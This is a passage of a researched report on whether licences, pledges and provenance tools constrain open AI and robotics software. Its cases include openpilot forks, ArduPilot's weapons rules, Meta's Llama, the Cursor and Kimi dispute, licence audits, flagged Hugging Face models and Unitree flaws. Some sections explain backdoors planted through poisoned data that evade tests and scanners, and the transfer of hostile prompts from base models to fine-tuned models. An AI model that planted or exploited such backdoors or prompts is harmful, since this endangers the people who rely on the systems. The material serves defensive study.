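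Apilot, a fork mainly for Hyundai and Kia cars, has a setting for that last feature. Another lets the car follow the one ahead more closely, and carries a warning about the risk of a collision. According to Apilot's README, comma.ai has put the fork on a list of bad or unsafe forks, probably because of its changes to driver monitoring and its convenience features. The README warns that comma.ai will ban any device that uploads data while running Apilot, and that users are responsible for any ban or accident. It also keeps openpilot's section on the MIT licence. Apilot may therefore comply with the licence while breaking the safety policy.

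A ban can't stop anyone from driving with Apilot, because the software doesn't need comma.ai's servers to steer a car. An owner can also avoid the ban by turning off the uploads. Installing a fork is easy, because comma.ai's device lets the owner enter the web address of other software during setup. The company could lock the device, but that would remove much of what attracts outside developers. People could also still run openpilot on an ordinary PC with a webcam, a panda and a cable harness.

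The ban works best on people who want the company's services, or who want their fork to be popular with people who do. It does nothing to protect people in other cars. It may also leave comma.ai knowing less about the most dangerous forks, because it no longer receives recordings of how they drive.

### Pledges without penalties

ArduPilot's developers have less to withhold than comma.ai, although armies have used their autopilot in war. Their code of conduct (ArduPilot, 2018) commits the development team not to knowingly support or facilitate weaponisation. If a vehicle might become a weapon, they should try to find out what the work is for. The code of conduct also prohibits them from knowingly designing, testing or using armed systems that run ArduPilot, even when they are not representing the project.

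ArduPilot's maintainers can reject a contributor's code or ban the contributor. But the code of conduct binds only people who choose to join the team, so it does not bind a soldier who just downloads the program. In the forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a developer acknowledged that people had used ArduPilot as a weapon in numerous conflicts. The developer wrote that the team could do little except refuse to support or advertise such uses.

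Refusing support matters most to someone who needs a new feature. Operation Spider's Web apparently needed only ordinary features such as route planning and navigation. Another participant in the thread was uneasy that ArduPilot helps hobbyists drop bags of flour on a target, because dropping a bomb requires the same calculation.

ArduPilot has since written rules that forbid AI coding assistants from generating code that supports weaponisation. The rules are in a text file in the repository, so an assistant working on a fork may read them and refuse, but the fork's owner can delete the file first.

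Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree made a similar promise in an open letter, which Axios reproduced in *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022). They pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose mobile robots or the software they develop for them, and not to support others who do. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical features that would make misuse harder.

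The letter provides for no inspector, complaints procedure or penalty. It also doesn't rule out military work, because the signatories don't object to "existing technologies" that states use for defence. The armed Unitree robots in Chinese state media don't prove that the company broke its pledge, because someone else may have armed them after the sale. It is fairer to ask whether Unitree did enough to review its customers, but this is hard to judge because the signatories promised to do so only "when possible".

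The signatories conceded that their commitment was not enough and asked governments to prohibit misuse. A pledge like this still gives journalists and employees a standard to hold a company to. It has the most effect when a company's customers care about the issue and the least when its biggest customer is an army.

### What each type of licence requires

A licence can bind more people than a pledge because it applies to everyone who copies the work, including people who never deal with its authors.

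| Type | Examples | What a copier must do | Can it forbid weapons? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permissive | MIT, Apache 2.0 | Keep the licence text and copyright notices | No |
| Copyleft | GPL | Share the source code of any version they distribute, under the same licence | No |
| Behavioural-use | OpenRAIL-M, Meta's Llama licences | Avoid the listed uses and pass the list on | Yes |

The first two types of licence can't forbid weapons and still count as open source. The Open Source Initiative, which approves licences, doesn't allow them to discriminate against any person, group or field of activity, including warfare. ArduPilot uses version 3 of the GPL, which also forbids anyone to add further restrictions. The developers therefore can't write their weapons rule into the licence and have to rely on the code of conduct instead.

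Behavioural-use licences are designed to keep restrictions on use in force when a model is copied. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) explains how this works for the model from BigCode, a project that develops AI for writing code. Anyone who shares the model, or a modified version, must include the same or similar restrictions in their own terms. They must also keep the model card, a document that describes the model, and supply an equally good one for a modified version.

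Licences that restrict use are common but not dominant. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 17.8 percent of the models it examined had custom licences with use restrictions. Another 3.4 percent were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate use policy.

The restrictions differ between licences. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) analysed the licences of more than 170,000 model repositories and recommended standard clauses, because the variety could confuse users and weaken the licences' effect. A robot developer who combines three models may have to comply with three different lists of forbidden uses.

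### Who can sue, and for what

Copyright law normally requires permission to copy someone else's work, and a licence grants that permission on conditions. Someone who breaks a condition may lose the permission. The copyright owner can then sue for infringement and ask a court to stop the distribution and award damages.

Courts have applied this reasoning to free software. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) cites *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, an American case about model railway software, in which the court treated open-source terms as enforceable copyright conditions. It also cites a 2024 French appeal ruling that awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange for breaking the GPL. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 a court in Milan held that a company had retroactively lost its permission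 by breaking an old version of the BSD licence, even though that is a permissive licence with very few conditions.

These cases all concerned notices or source code, but a ban on weapons is harder to enforce through copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a US appeals court held that breaking a licence term is infringement only if the term relates to a right that copyright gives the owner, such as copying or adapting the work. Someone who arms a robot that runs a lawful copy of the software may not have copied anything new. The owner might have only a claim for breach of contract, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. This matters for forks because someone who gets a model from a friend or a file-sharing site may never have accepted the developer's terms.

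Only the copyright owner can sue over a breach of the software's licence, so someone injured by an armed robot has to sue the attacker under ordinary injury law. To enforce the licence, the owner has to discover the breach, identify the user, pay lawyers and find a court that can make the user obey. A university laboratory that gave its code away has little reason to do all this.

### Whether copyright protects weights

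Copyright protects what people create, and it clearly covers a reward function that an engineer wrote. It is much less certain that copyright covers weights, because a computer calculates them. For the Unitree walking policy, engineers chose the reward, the network's shape and the training settings, and the training program then calculated all of the roughly 190,000 numbers in the policy.

One argument is that these choices, together with the selection of training data, are creative enough for copyright to protect the resulting weights. The opposing argument is that copyright covers the training recipe but not every weight it produces. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) finds no consensus on how open-source principles apply to weights.

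If copyright does not cover weights, nobody would need a copyright licence to copy them, so a developer who licenses weights alone would have to rely on contract to enforce the licence's conditions. Henderson and Lemley, legal scholars cited by Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, consider many of the restrictions in AI companies' terms of use legally fragile for this kind of reason.

The training pipeline has firmer legal protection than the policy it produces. A court could enforce the licence on ETH Zurich's code against a company that republished the code without the notices, and still find that anyone may copy the trained weights.

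### Copyleft for models, and a simpler permissive licence

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* that copyleft, which is meant to keep improved versions open, doesn't do so reliably for models. A company could take a GPL-licensed model, improve it and keep the result closed "without violating any terms".

The GPL requires people who distribute a modified program to share its source code, the form that programmers edit. It is unclear what counts as source code for a model. It could be the weights, the training code, the training data or all three, and the licence doesn't define any of them. A company that fine-tunes a model and lets customers use it through its own servers may not have distributed anything, so the requirement may not apply. A related licence, the AGPL, covers software that people use over a network, but it leaves the same uncertainty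 about what counts as a model's source code.

No court has ruled on this question. Yuskeselieva (2026) points out in *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* that other readings of the GPL are possible. A company that relied on Duan's reading would be taking a legal risk, and so would a developer who relied on the GPL to keep a model open.

A model can also combine material under licences that weren't designed to be used together. Duan and colleagues give the example of MixLoRA. Its developers published it under Apache 2.0, but they built it on Llama 2, which has Meta's own licence, and trained it on data whose licence forbids commercial use. Someone who reads only the Apache licence could easily miss the restrictions in the other two.

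Duan and colleagues wrote a family of licences for models. In *Output derivatives clause* (April 2026), Duan proposed a new version of the family's copyleft licence that distinguishes a modified model from a distilled one, which is trained on the original's answers. Both would have to keep the licence, and the distilled model would also need a notice of where it came from.

The Linux Foundation has gone in the other direction with OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence for models, data and accompanying code that it released in May 2026. Dolan submitted it to the Open Source Initiative that August (*For Approval*, 2026). The licence grants permission under copyright, patent, database and trade-secret law, so it doesn't depend on whether copyright covers weights. Anyone who passes the material on must keep the licence text and notices, but the licence doesn't restrict what the model produces. Anyone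 who sues over a patent or copyright in the model loses the permission, unless the other side sued first.

Critics have objected to that last rule. Chestek (2026), a lawyer, warned in a reply to *For Approval* that a user could lose the licence, and perhaps a whole business, for failing to do something impossible. In another reply, Maffulli (2026) quotes Duan's argument from the same discussion that users can't know whether a model contains their own work, so they might give up a copyright claim before they know they have one.

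OpenMDW makes honest reuse simpler, but it doesn't limit misuse, because it lets people deal in the material "without restriction". The Linux Foundation (2026) announced that NVIDIA plans to use the licence for future versions of its GR00T humanoid robot models, so the licence would allow an army to fine-tune them.

### The Chinese military researchers who used Llama

Meta's terms for Llama forbid its use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", as well as weapons development. In June 2024, six Chinese researchers published a paper on ChatBIT, a model they had built on Llama to collect intelligence and help with operational decisions. The researchers came from three institutions, two of which belong to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Reuters).

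A Beijing military institute's use of Meta's models looks like a clear breach of Meta's terms. Meta called any use of its models by the Chinese army "unauthorized" and said it took measures to prevent misuse, but Pomfret and Pang noted that it had few ways to enforce its terms once the models were public. Meta could have sued, but a California court's judgment would have little effect on the institute.

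The legal claim depends partly on which model the researchers used, and that is unclear. Pomfret and Pang describe it as Llama 2 but give its release date as February 2023, when Meta released the first LLaMA. Llama 2 came out that July. If the researchers used the first version, they may have got it from the copy leaked on 4chan, and so might never have agreed to any terms.

The researchers named Llama in their paper, so they apparently did not expect trouble from Meta. An institute that kept quiet about using the model would probably have escaped notice. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, which the United States has designated as having ties to the Chinese army, also wrote openly about using Llama 2 for strategies to jam aircraft electronics.

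It is unclear how much the Chinese army gained. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's abilities, and the model's developers had fine-tuned it on only 100,000 military dialogue records. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what the researchers had achieved. She had an interest in playing down the model's importance, but the project does seem modest given how little data it used.

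In November 2024 Meta changed its policy to allow military use by the US government, according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore. A copyright owner can make exceptions for anyone, so a ban on military use may end up applying only to other countries' armies. But the change is also evidence that the ban had some force, because American agencies and their contractors would not have needed an exception if they had been willing to ignore the terms.

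### Cursor, Rakuten and the duty to give credit

Attribution terms restrict users much less than a ban on military work does, but companies still don't always give credit. On 19 March 2026 Cursor, whose AI coding tool has over a million daily users, launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot.

Cursor's use of a Kimi model became public within hours. Yuskeselieva writes that an independent developer found the connection in responses from Cursor's servers, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot employees. The model's internal name began with "kimi-k2p5". Cursor then confirmed the connection, and a co-founder admitted that the company should have disclosed the base model at launch. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model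 had gone into the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026).

Kimi K2.5 has an MIT licence with an added condition that large commercial products must display the name "Kimi K2.5", according to Recording Law's *What Model Is Cursor's Composer 2.0?* (2026). *Cursor's Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* puts the threshold at 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Cursor probably has far too few users to reach the first figure, so whether it must display the name would depend on its revenue.

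Cursor probably did not break the licence. Moonshot congratulated the company and said it had used the model through Fireworks, a hosting company, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). An owner can agree different terms with one customer from those it offers the public, and the terms of this deal are private. Moonshot also had good reason to be gracious, because the story advertised its model to Cursor's customers.

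Publicity, rather than the licence, therefore made Cursor explain itself. People noticed because Cursor had left the model's original name visible, and because a company with a million users attracts attention. A small firm that renamed the model more carefully might never have had to explain itself.

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, raised a similar question that month with a language model built on DeepSeek V3. The ordinary MIT licence, which DeepSeek used for a later version of V3, requires anyone who copies the model to keep the copyright notice and licence text, but not to tell users which model they copied. A company can comply by including a text file that few customers will open. A developer who wants public credit needs a clause like Moonshot's and has to be willing to enforce it.

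### Three audits of the paperwork

Individual cases can't show how often people comply. James Jewitt and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada have published three large audits of what happens to licences as people turn datasets into models and models into applications. They collected the licence labels on Hugging Face, searched GitHub for Python programs that use the models, and checked that each program loads the model rather than just mentioning it in a comment. They then used a scanning tool to identify the programs' own licences.

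| Date | Sample | What the team checked | Main results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | 364,917 datasets, 1.6 million models and 136,375 GitHub repositories | Whether each licence is compatible with the one before it | Conflicts in 17.5 percent of links from dataset to model and 35.5 percent from model to application |
| February 2026 | 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application | Whether items with permissive labels include the licence text and a copyright notice | 96.5 percent of datasets and 95.8 percent of models lack the full text |
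| July 2026 | 232,270 such chains | Whether the type of licence stays the same along the chain | 62.3 percent include an item with no declared licence, and each restrictive type survives in under 7 percent |

The 35.5 percent conflict rate in the September audit depends heavily on one legal judgement. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) assume that an application must carry the terms of any model it includes under a behavioural-use licence. Permissively licensed applications that use such models account for 84.9 percent of the conflicts they found. If these cases don't count as conflicts, the rate falls to 5.3 percent. The team got 3.2 percent when it applied the European Union's compatibility rules, which don't cover these newer licences.

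A Python program can name a model in a single line, and the user's computer then downloads the weights from Hugging Face. The program's author hasn't passed on the model and may have no duty to include its licence, but the user still has to follow the model's terms. Many of the programs may work this way, so counting every one as a violation probably overstates how many authors have broken a licence, though it does show how easily users can miss the restrictions.

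The team's software found a compatible licence for the application in 86.4 percent of these conflicts. This suggests that many developers chose the wrong licence out of habit and did not need to break anyone's terms.

In February, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues found that most missing licence texts and copyright notices were left out by the original publishers. Only 3.2 percent of the models labelled with permissive licences had both, compared with 74.2 percent of the GitHub applications. Among 462 items from 15 major organisations on Hugging Face, only seven had both. The difference is probably because GitHub projects usually include a licence file, while Hugging Face users tend to record the licence as a label on the model's page.

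Developers can't preserve a licence text that the publisher never supplied. All-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular text-processing model used by 907 applications, was labelled free to use but had no full licence text. The developers of those applications may in theory lack valid permission, but it would be odd for the publisher to sue them for not keeping a file it had left out, and courts might find that the label itself implied permission.

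Credit often disappeared even when the publisher had documented a model or dataset properly. Only 121 of 2,104 links from such models to applications (5.75 percent) preserved the model's copyright notice. For links from such datasets to the models trained on them, the figure was 16 of 58, a small sample.

By July the team could trace whether licence restrictions were kept downstream. Permissive licences were kept from dataset to application in 95.1 percent of cases, but behavioural-use licences were kept from model to application in only 4.2 percent. Of 321 applications that used BigCode's StarCoder model and declared a licence, 314 had dropped its behavioural-use label.

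A tenth of the datasets without a licence label accounted for 89.5 percent of the cases in which a model with a definite licence had used such data. ImageNet-1K, a widely used collection of images, reached 1,709 applications this way. One such dataset can affect thousands of chains, which inflates the total but also means that a few dataset owners could fix much of the problem.

The three audits come from the same team and use overlapping data and methods, so they don't independently confirm one another. Their chains also come from an unusual minority of models, since only 7.1 percent of those on Hugging Face declare their training data. The general finding that restrictions get lost is still convincing, because the rates for permissive and restrictive licences are so far apart.

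### Missing paperwork is not misuse

None of the audits looked at what the applications do. A program that dropped StarCoder's label may only help students finish their homework, which harms nobody and may not break any restriction. ChatBIT's developers could have included every notice that Meta asked for and still used the model for military work. Whether developers include the required labels and notices is therefore poor evidence of whether they are deliberately misusing a model.

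Missing licence documents can make accidental misuse more likely, because companies that want to obey the terms may never see them. For example, a hospital that buys software built on StarCoder may not learn that the model's licence restricts some medical uses.

Researchers could measure misuse directly on a small scale. Two people could read the documentation of StarCoder's 314 applications in a few weeks and count how many do something the licence forbids. They would miss private uses, but they would learn whether lost labels lead to forbidden uses in public software.

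### Whom licences deter

A licence deters someone who has more to lose from breaking it than from obeying it. As a rough guide,

expected loss = chance of discovery × chance that the owner acts × cost to the user

Suppose a large company that breaks a licence has a 50 percent chance of being discovered, and the owner acts on one discovery in five. If action costs the company $10 million in damages and lost business, its expected loss is $1 million, much more than the cost of having a lawyer read the licence. An anonymous developer with a 5 percent chance of discovery, a 5 percent chance of action and $10,000 to lose has an expected loss of $25. These figures are invented, but the difference between the two users is realistic. An army in another country has an expected loss close to zero, even if everyone knows it broke the licence.

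Companies take licences seriously. Dolan reports that the Linux Foundation revised OpenMDW after feedback from corporate legal teams, and Cursor had a commercial agreement for Kimi K2.5, though it didn't tell its users about the model. Universities, hospitals and defence contractors in the developer's own country also have lawyers, reputations to protect and assets that a court can reach. Hobbyists may comply because they want to belong to a project, as sunnypilot's developers do.

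Licences therefore restrain the users who were least likely to cause serious deliberate harm. They are still worth having because a careless company can hurt many people. But a publisher who fears a foreign army or a criminal group should not count on a licence to stop them. Jewitt and colleagues advise owners to add contracts or gated access if they need downstream users to comply.

A robot manufacturer has more power over its users than a software publisher does. It can write a ban on weapons into the sales contract, which binds the buyer whether or not copyright covers the robot's control policy. If the buyer breaks the contract, the manufacturer can refuse repairs, spare parts and further sales. Unitree could do this under its 2022 promise, but it would have to check what its university customers do with the robots after delivery.

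## Whether flaws and origins can be traced through copies

Licence labels often disappear as people copy and adapt models. Missing records also become a safety problem when someone finds a dangerous flaw in a model or robot program, because nobody can tell which copies need the repair. The severity depends on how often copies carry flaws and whether anyone can work out what a copy came from.

### How a copy inherits a flaw and misses the repair

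Suppose a laboratory publishes a robot program in January with an error in its emergency stop. A company forks the program in March, and the laboratory fixes the error in May. A fork made in June would include the fix, but the company's fork keeps the error until someone at the company notices the fix and adds it. If the company has since rewritten the emergency stop, the laboratory's fix may not work with the new code, in which case the company's engineers will have to write their own.

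GitHub tells the owner of a labelled fork how many changes the fork is missing, but it doesn't notify a company that uploaded the code under a new name. Even a company that follows the original closely can miss fixes if it relies on a single version. Unitree's instructions for the G1, for example, specify one version of ETH Zurich's learning library.

Model weights are harder to repair than code. A programmer can often fix a program by changing a few lines, which the owners of forks can copy. A developer who fixes a model usually publishes a new set of weights, and anyone who fine-tuned the old set has to repeat the fine-tuning and testing.

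Fine-tuning also leaves many weaknesses in place. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues, who found that hostile prompts designed for a base model worked better on its fine-tuned derivatives than prompts designed for unrelated models. An attacker can therefore test prompts on a free base model before using them against a company's private version of it.

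A modern model can have hundreds of ancestors, such as datasets and other models. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced 409 ancestors for the language model Olmo 3 Instruct, some of them eight steps back, and 465 for NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super. These counts are minimums because they include only documented ancestors, so a model with few known ancestors may just have poor records.

### Where a flaw can be

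Some model files can run malicious instructions when opened. Many developers save models in pickle, a Python format that can hold such instructions as well as numbers. A newer format, Safetensors, holds only the numbers and a description of how they are arranged.

The flaw can also be in the software around a model. Attackers once altered the package that loads YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models, so that it ran cryptocurrency-mining malware. Checking the model file would not have revealed the malware, because it was in the package. Datasets can carry malicious code too, as in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face.

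Poisoned training data is harder to detect. Someone plants examples in a dataset so that the model learns behaviour its developer did not intend. Such behaviour is called a backdoor if it appears only in response to a particular trigger. For example, a delivery robot might work normally until a certain sticker appears in its camera's view, then stop. Tests without the sticker would not reveal the backdoor, and a file scanner would find only ordinary numbers. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* reports that one detection method, by Zhong and Raghunathan, relies on the base model's weights and works less well without them. Investigators therefore have a better chance of finding a backdoor if they know which base model was used.

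The best-known attempt to spread a backdoor through open software was in XZ Utils, the Linux compression tool. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years, became a maintainer, and put a backdoor into two versions released in early 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it that March because logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. An essential part of the backdoor was in the release files but not in the repository that other programmers could review.

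### What happened to 16,977 flagged models

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, followed 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. They counted a model as vulnerable if Protect AI's database listed it under any of three threats: code that runs when someone opens the file, a backdoor built into the network's structure, or unsafe operations that run while the model is in use.

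A flag is an automated warning and does not prove that anyone planted an attack. The flagged models include the official YOLO11, which has 100 declared derivatives, and a tiny model that Hugging Face made for its own tests.

The researchers searched GitHub for the models' exact names, looked for software packages from the same repositories, followed the parent labels on Hugging Face, and checked Spaces, the web apps that Hugging Face hosts.

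| Where they looked | Flagged models found there | How far these had spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives with 22,963 downloads |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

These flaws spread much more through direct use than through fine-tuning. Of the 419 derivatives, 43 (about 10 percent) had flags of their own. Protect AI had scanned at least 1.4 million repositories, and no more than about 1.2 percent of those had flags, so a derivative of a flagged model was at least eight times as likely as an average model to be flagged. Inheritance is one possible reason. Another is that people who work with the same family of models often use the same tools and file formats. Of the 3,765 flagged models that declared a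 parent, only 57 had a flagged parent, so most of these flaws were apparently introduced with the new upload.

One flagged model, which judges whether text is positive or negative, had over 655,000 downloads, and the researchers found it in 449 repositories, 82 apps and 24 fine-tuned derivatives. Only four of those derivatives had switched to Safetensors. Protect AI had not scanned most of the others, so the 10 percent figure may be too low.

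Nguyen and colleagues also studied how programs use the flagged models, in 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories. None of the recurring patterns in the code included a check of the model's origin or integrity. In the most common frameworks, they found 553 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that matched its flaw. Of these, 533 involved unsafe files. In 261 of those 533 cases, the programmer had left out or turned off an available protection, and in the other 272 the loading function had none.

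The researchers read the code but didn't run it, so the study measures exposure, not actual attacks. Some of the programs may never run the risky line. The study also misses private code and poisoned data, which the scanner doesn't look for.

A warning on a model's web page does little good when a program downloads the model automatically. In ordinary software, tools such as GitHub's Dependabot alert programmers when a component has a known flaw. Nguyen and colleagues propose building a similar warning into the functions that download models. This is promising because many frameworks rely on the same few functions, so changing those would protect many programs.

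### The Bluetooth flaws in Unitree's robots

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in how Unitree's robots use Bluetooth to set up Wi-Fi. It let a stranger within Bluetooth range take complete control of a robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the flaw affected two robot dogs, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. All four share firmware, the built-in software that runs a device, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database.

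INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity agency's record of the same flaw, states that all Unitree firmware comes from one codebase, "MIT Cheetah", and that the G1 and Go2 versions are its two major forks. If so, Unitree copied MIT's control software. The record includes no matching code, so the claim is a lead rather than proof. The record also doesn't trace the Wi-Fi flaw to MIT.

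In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed two more flaws in the G1 EDU, a separate model from the basic G1. Attackers could exploit one over Bluetooth and the other over a network. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected by the Bluetooth flaw. Unitree's cloud service had made the Bluetooth attack possible by giving any logged-in customer the secret key to any G1 EDU, without checking who owned the robot, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026).

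In July, before the disclosure, Unitree protected every robot at once by adding the missing check to its servers. Fixing the errors in the robot's own software requires new firmware. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, and it reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not tested it (Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026)).

When The Hacker News reported on the 2026 flaws, it was still unconfirmed whether they affect other Unitree robots. The shared firmware behind the 2025 flaw is a good reason to check, but it doesn't prove that other robots are affected, because Unitree may have changed one robot's software without changing another's. Laflamme said that a hacked G1 could infect another, but he tested this on only two robots in one room. If Unitree published a list of the software components in each robot, owners could quickly see which machines to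 test.

Fixes do not always reach robots. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) describes an investigation by Benn Jordan that found a known, year-old flaw in a Unitree robot dog. Modern Robotics reports that only 127 of 255 robot-specific entries in a new public database of robot flaws had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90 percent for AI software. Some of the remaining flaws may have unrecorded fixes.

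### Family trees on Hugging Face

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can name its parent model and say whether they fine-tuned, compressed or merged it. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected this information for 1.86 million models and linked each child to its declared parent. The family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 had 147 models over five generations, and some families went back nearly 40.

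The researchers then compared the text of the models' pages, mainly by counting how often each term appeared. Models in the same family resembled one another more than random pairs did. But two fine-tuned models with the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, because developers tend to change the same things. Developers list fewer languages, usually keeping or adding English, and write less documentation. A derivative's model card was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 percent of derivatives had cards with wording that marks automatically generated text.

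The licence changed in 15 percent of 320,065 parent-child links, mostly from restrictive to more permissive terms, which agrees with the licence audits. Someone who reads only the derivative's page may also miss the original developer's warnings.

Laufer and colleagues could study only parentage that someone had declared. Horwitz and colleagues, cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), had earlier found that more than 60 percent of Hugging Face models documented no parent. Developers trained some of those models from scratch, so the share with an undeclared parent must be lower, by an unknown amount. Declared parents may also be wrong, since Hugging Face cannot verify them. To find declared parents for its family trees, *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) had to search several fields in turn because no single one was complete.

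### What publishers and users do about missing records

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in their software. Only 27.9 percent of the publishers and 31.4 percent of the users had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent.

| Obstacle to tracing | Publishers | Users |
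| --- | --- | --- |
| Information scattered across several sites | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| Base model not documented by its creators | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Several overlapping changes, hard to separate | 36.0% | 24.2% |
| No standard format for ancestry | 34.0% | 27.4% |

Publishers put some information where many users don't expect it. Two-thirds of the publishers surveyed put training settings in the README, a general description of the project, while 42 percent of the users expected them in a configuration file. The two groups' answers differed significantly for 16 of the 20 kinds of information covered. Publishers also leave information out, and about two-thirds said that time pressure often or always kept them from documenting a model fully.

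Publishers and users who suspect a flaw in a parent model mostly test how their own model behaves. Such tests can confirm a fault that they know how to trigger, but could easily miss a backdoor. When verifying a base model, 24 percent of publishers and 15 percent of users inspect the weights or audit the model by hand, while most rely on its labels, papers or reputation.

Only about 7 percent of the publishers and 5 percent of the users invited took part. People who answer a survey about documentation probably care about it more than most, so the true tracing rates may be even lower.

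### Four tools on one invented robot

Four tools could fill these gaps, and each proves something different. In a hypothetical case, a company publishes Heron, an open-weight model that turns spoken requests into robot tasks. A university fine-tunes it for hospitals and calls the result Heron Ward. A manufacturer then installs Heron Ward in a delivery robot.

The company publishes a hash of Heron's file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, which is always 64 characters long with the widely used SHA-256. The university calculates the hash of its own download, and if the two codes match, it has exactly the same file as the company. But changing even one weight through fine-tuning gives a completely different hash, so the manufacturer can use a hash to check its copy of Heron Ward, but not to discover that Heron Ward came from Heron.

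An intruder who replaces the file could also replace the hash beside it, so the company adds a digital signature. It has a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone can look up:

signature = sign(private key, hash of the file)

The university uses the public key to check that the signature matches the file. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key approved that exact file, but not that the file is safe. The backdoored XZ Utils releases had valid signatures because the attacker was one of the maintainers. A signature also does not prove who made a model, since the manufacturer could sign an unchanged copy of Heron Ward under its own name.

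A bill of materials is a list of everything in a product. The robot's list includes Heron Ward, Heron, the hospital data and the software libraries, with their versions and hashes. If the company later announces a backdoor in Heron, the manufacturer can search its lists and find the affected robots within minutes. Without the list, the manufacturer might not realise that news about Heron concerns its robot. But if the university never mentioned Heron, it will probably be missing from the manufacturer's list.

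A model fingerprint doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, because it compares the models themselves. Fine-tuning usually makes only small changes to the weights, so a derivative's weights still point in nearly the same direction as its parent's. Cosine similarity measures this:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a and b are lists of weights from the same positions in two models. Suppose three of Heron's weights are 0.50, −0.20 and 0.10, and fine-tuning changes them to 0.51, −0.19 and 0.12. The similarity is 0.999. An unrelated model with 0.10, 0.30 and 0.10 in those positions scores 0. Real comparisons use far more weights. When Bin Adil and Aamir compared other models with the original language model Mistral-7B, a compressed copy scored 0.998 and an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

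A high score means that two models are probably related, but it doesn't show which came first, because the formula gives the same answer in either order. Both could also come from a third model. Distinguishing these possibilities requires upload dates and other records.

| Tool | What it proves | After fine-tuning | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hash | Two files are identical | Fails | Can't link a changed copy to the original |
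| Signature | A key holder approved this file | The new file needs a new signature | The approved file may be harmful |
| Bill of materials | Someone declared these components | Useful if the next developer updates it | Omissions and false entries |
| Fingerprint | Two models are probably related | Often still works | Deliberate disguise |

### How well fingerprints hold up

The modelDNA tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of the full 15 gigabytes or so, and compares the sample with a database of 37 base models. In a test on 15 real models, it identified the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one to find, and it made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. The results are strong, but the test was small. The true false-match rate could still be almost 3 percent, and at that rate a scan of 100,000 unrelated pairs would produce nearly 3,000 false matches. The tool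 reduces this risk by returning no verdict when the evidence is weak.

The tool can also estimate how much of each source model went into a merged model. If a developer mixes 70 percent of one model with 30 percent of another, the sampled weights are approximately the same mixture, so the tool can solve for the proportions. For one real merge, its estimates were within 0.011 of the published proportions.

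Developers add other fingerprints on purpose, usually by training the model to give a secret answer to a secret question. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of such methods, lists the changes a fingerprint should survive: further fine-tuning, compression, the removal of some weights, and merging.

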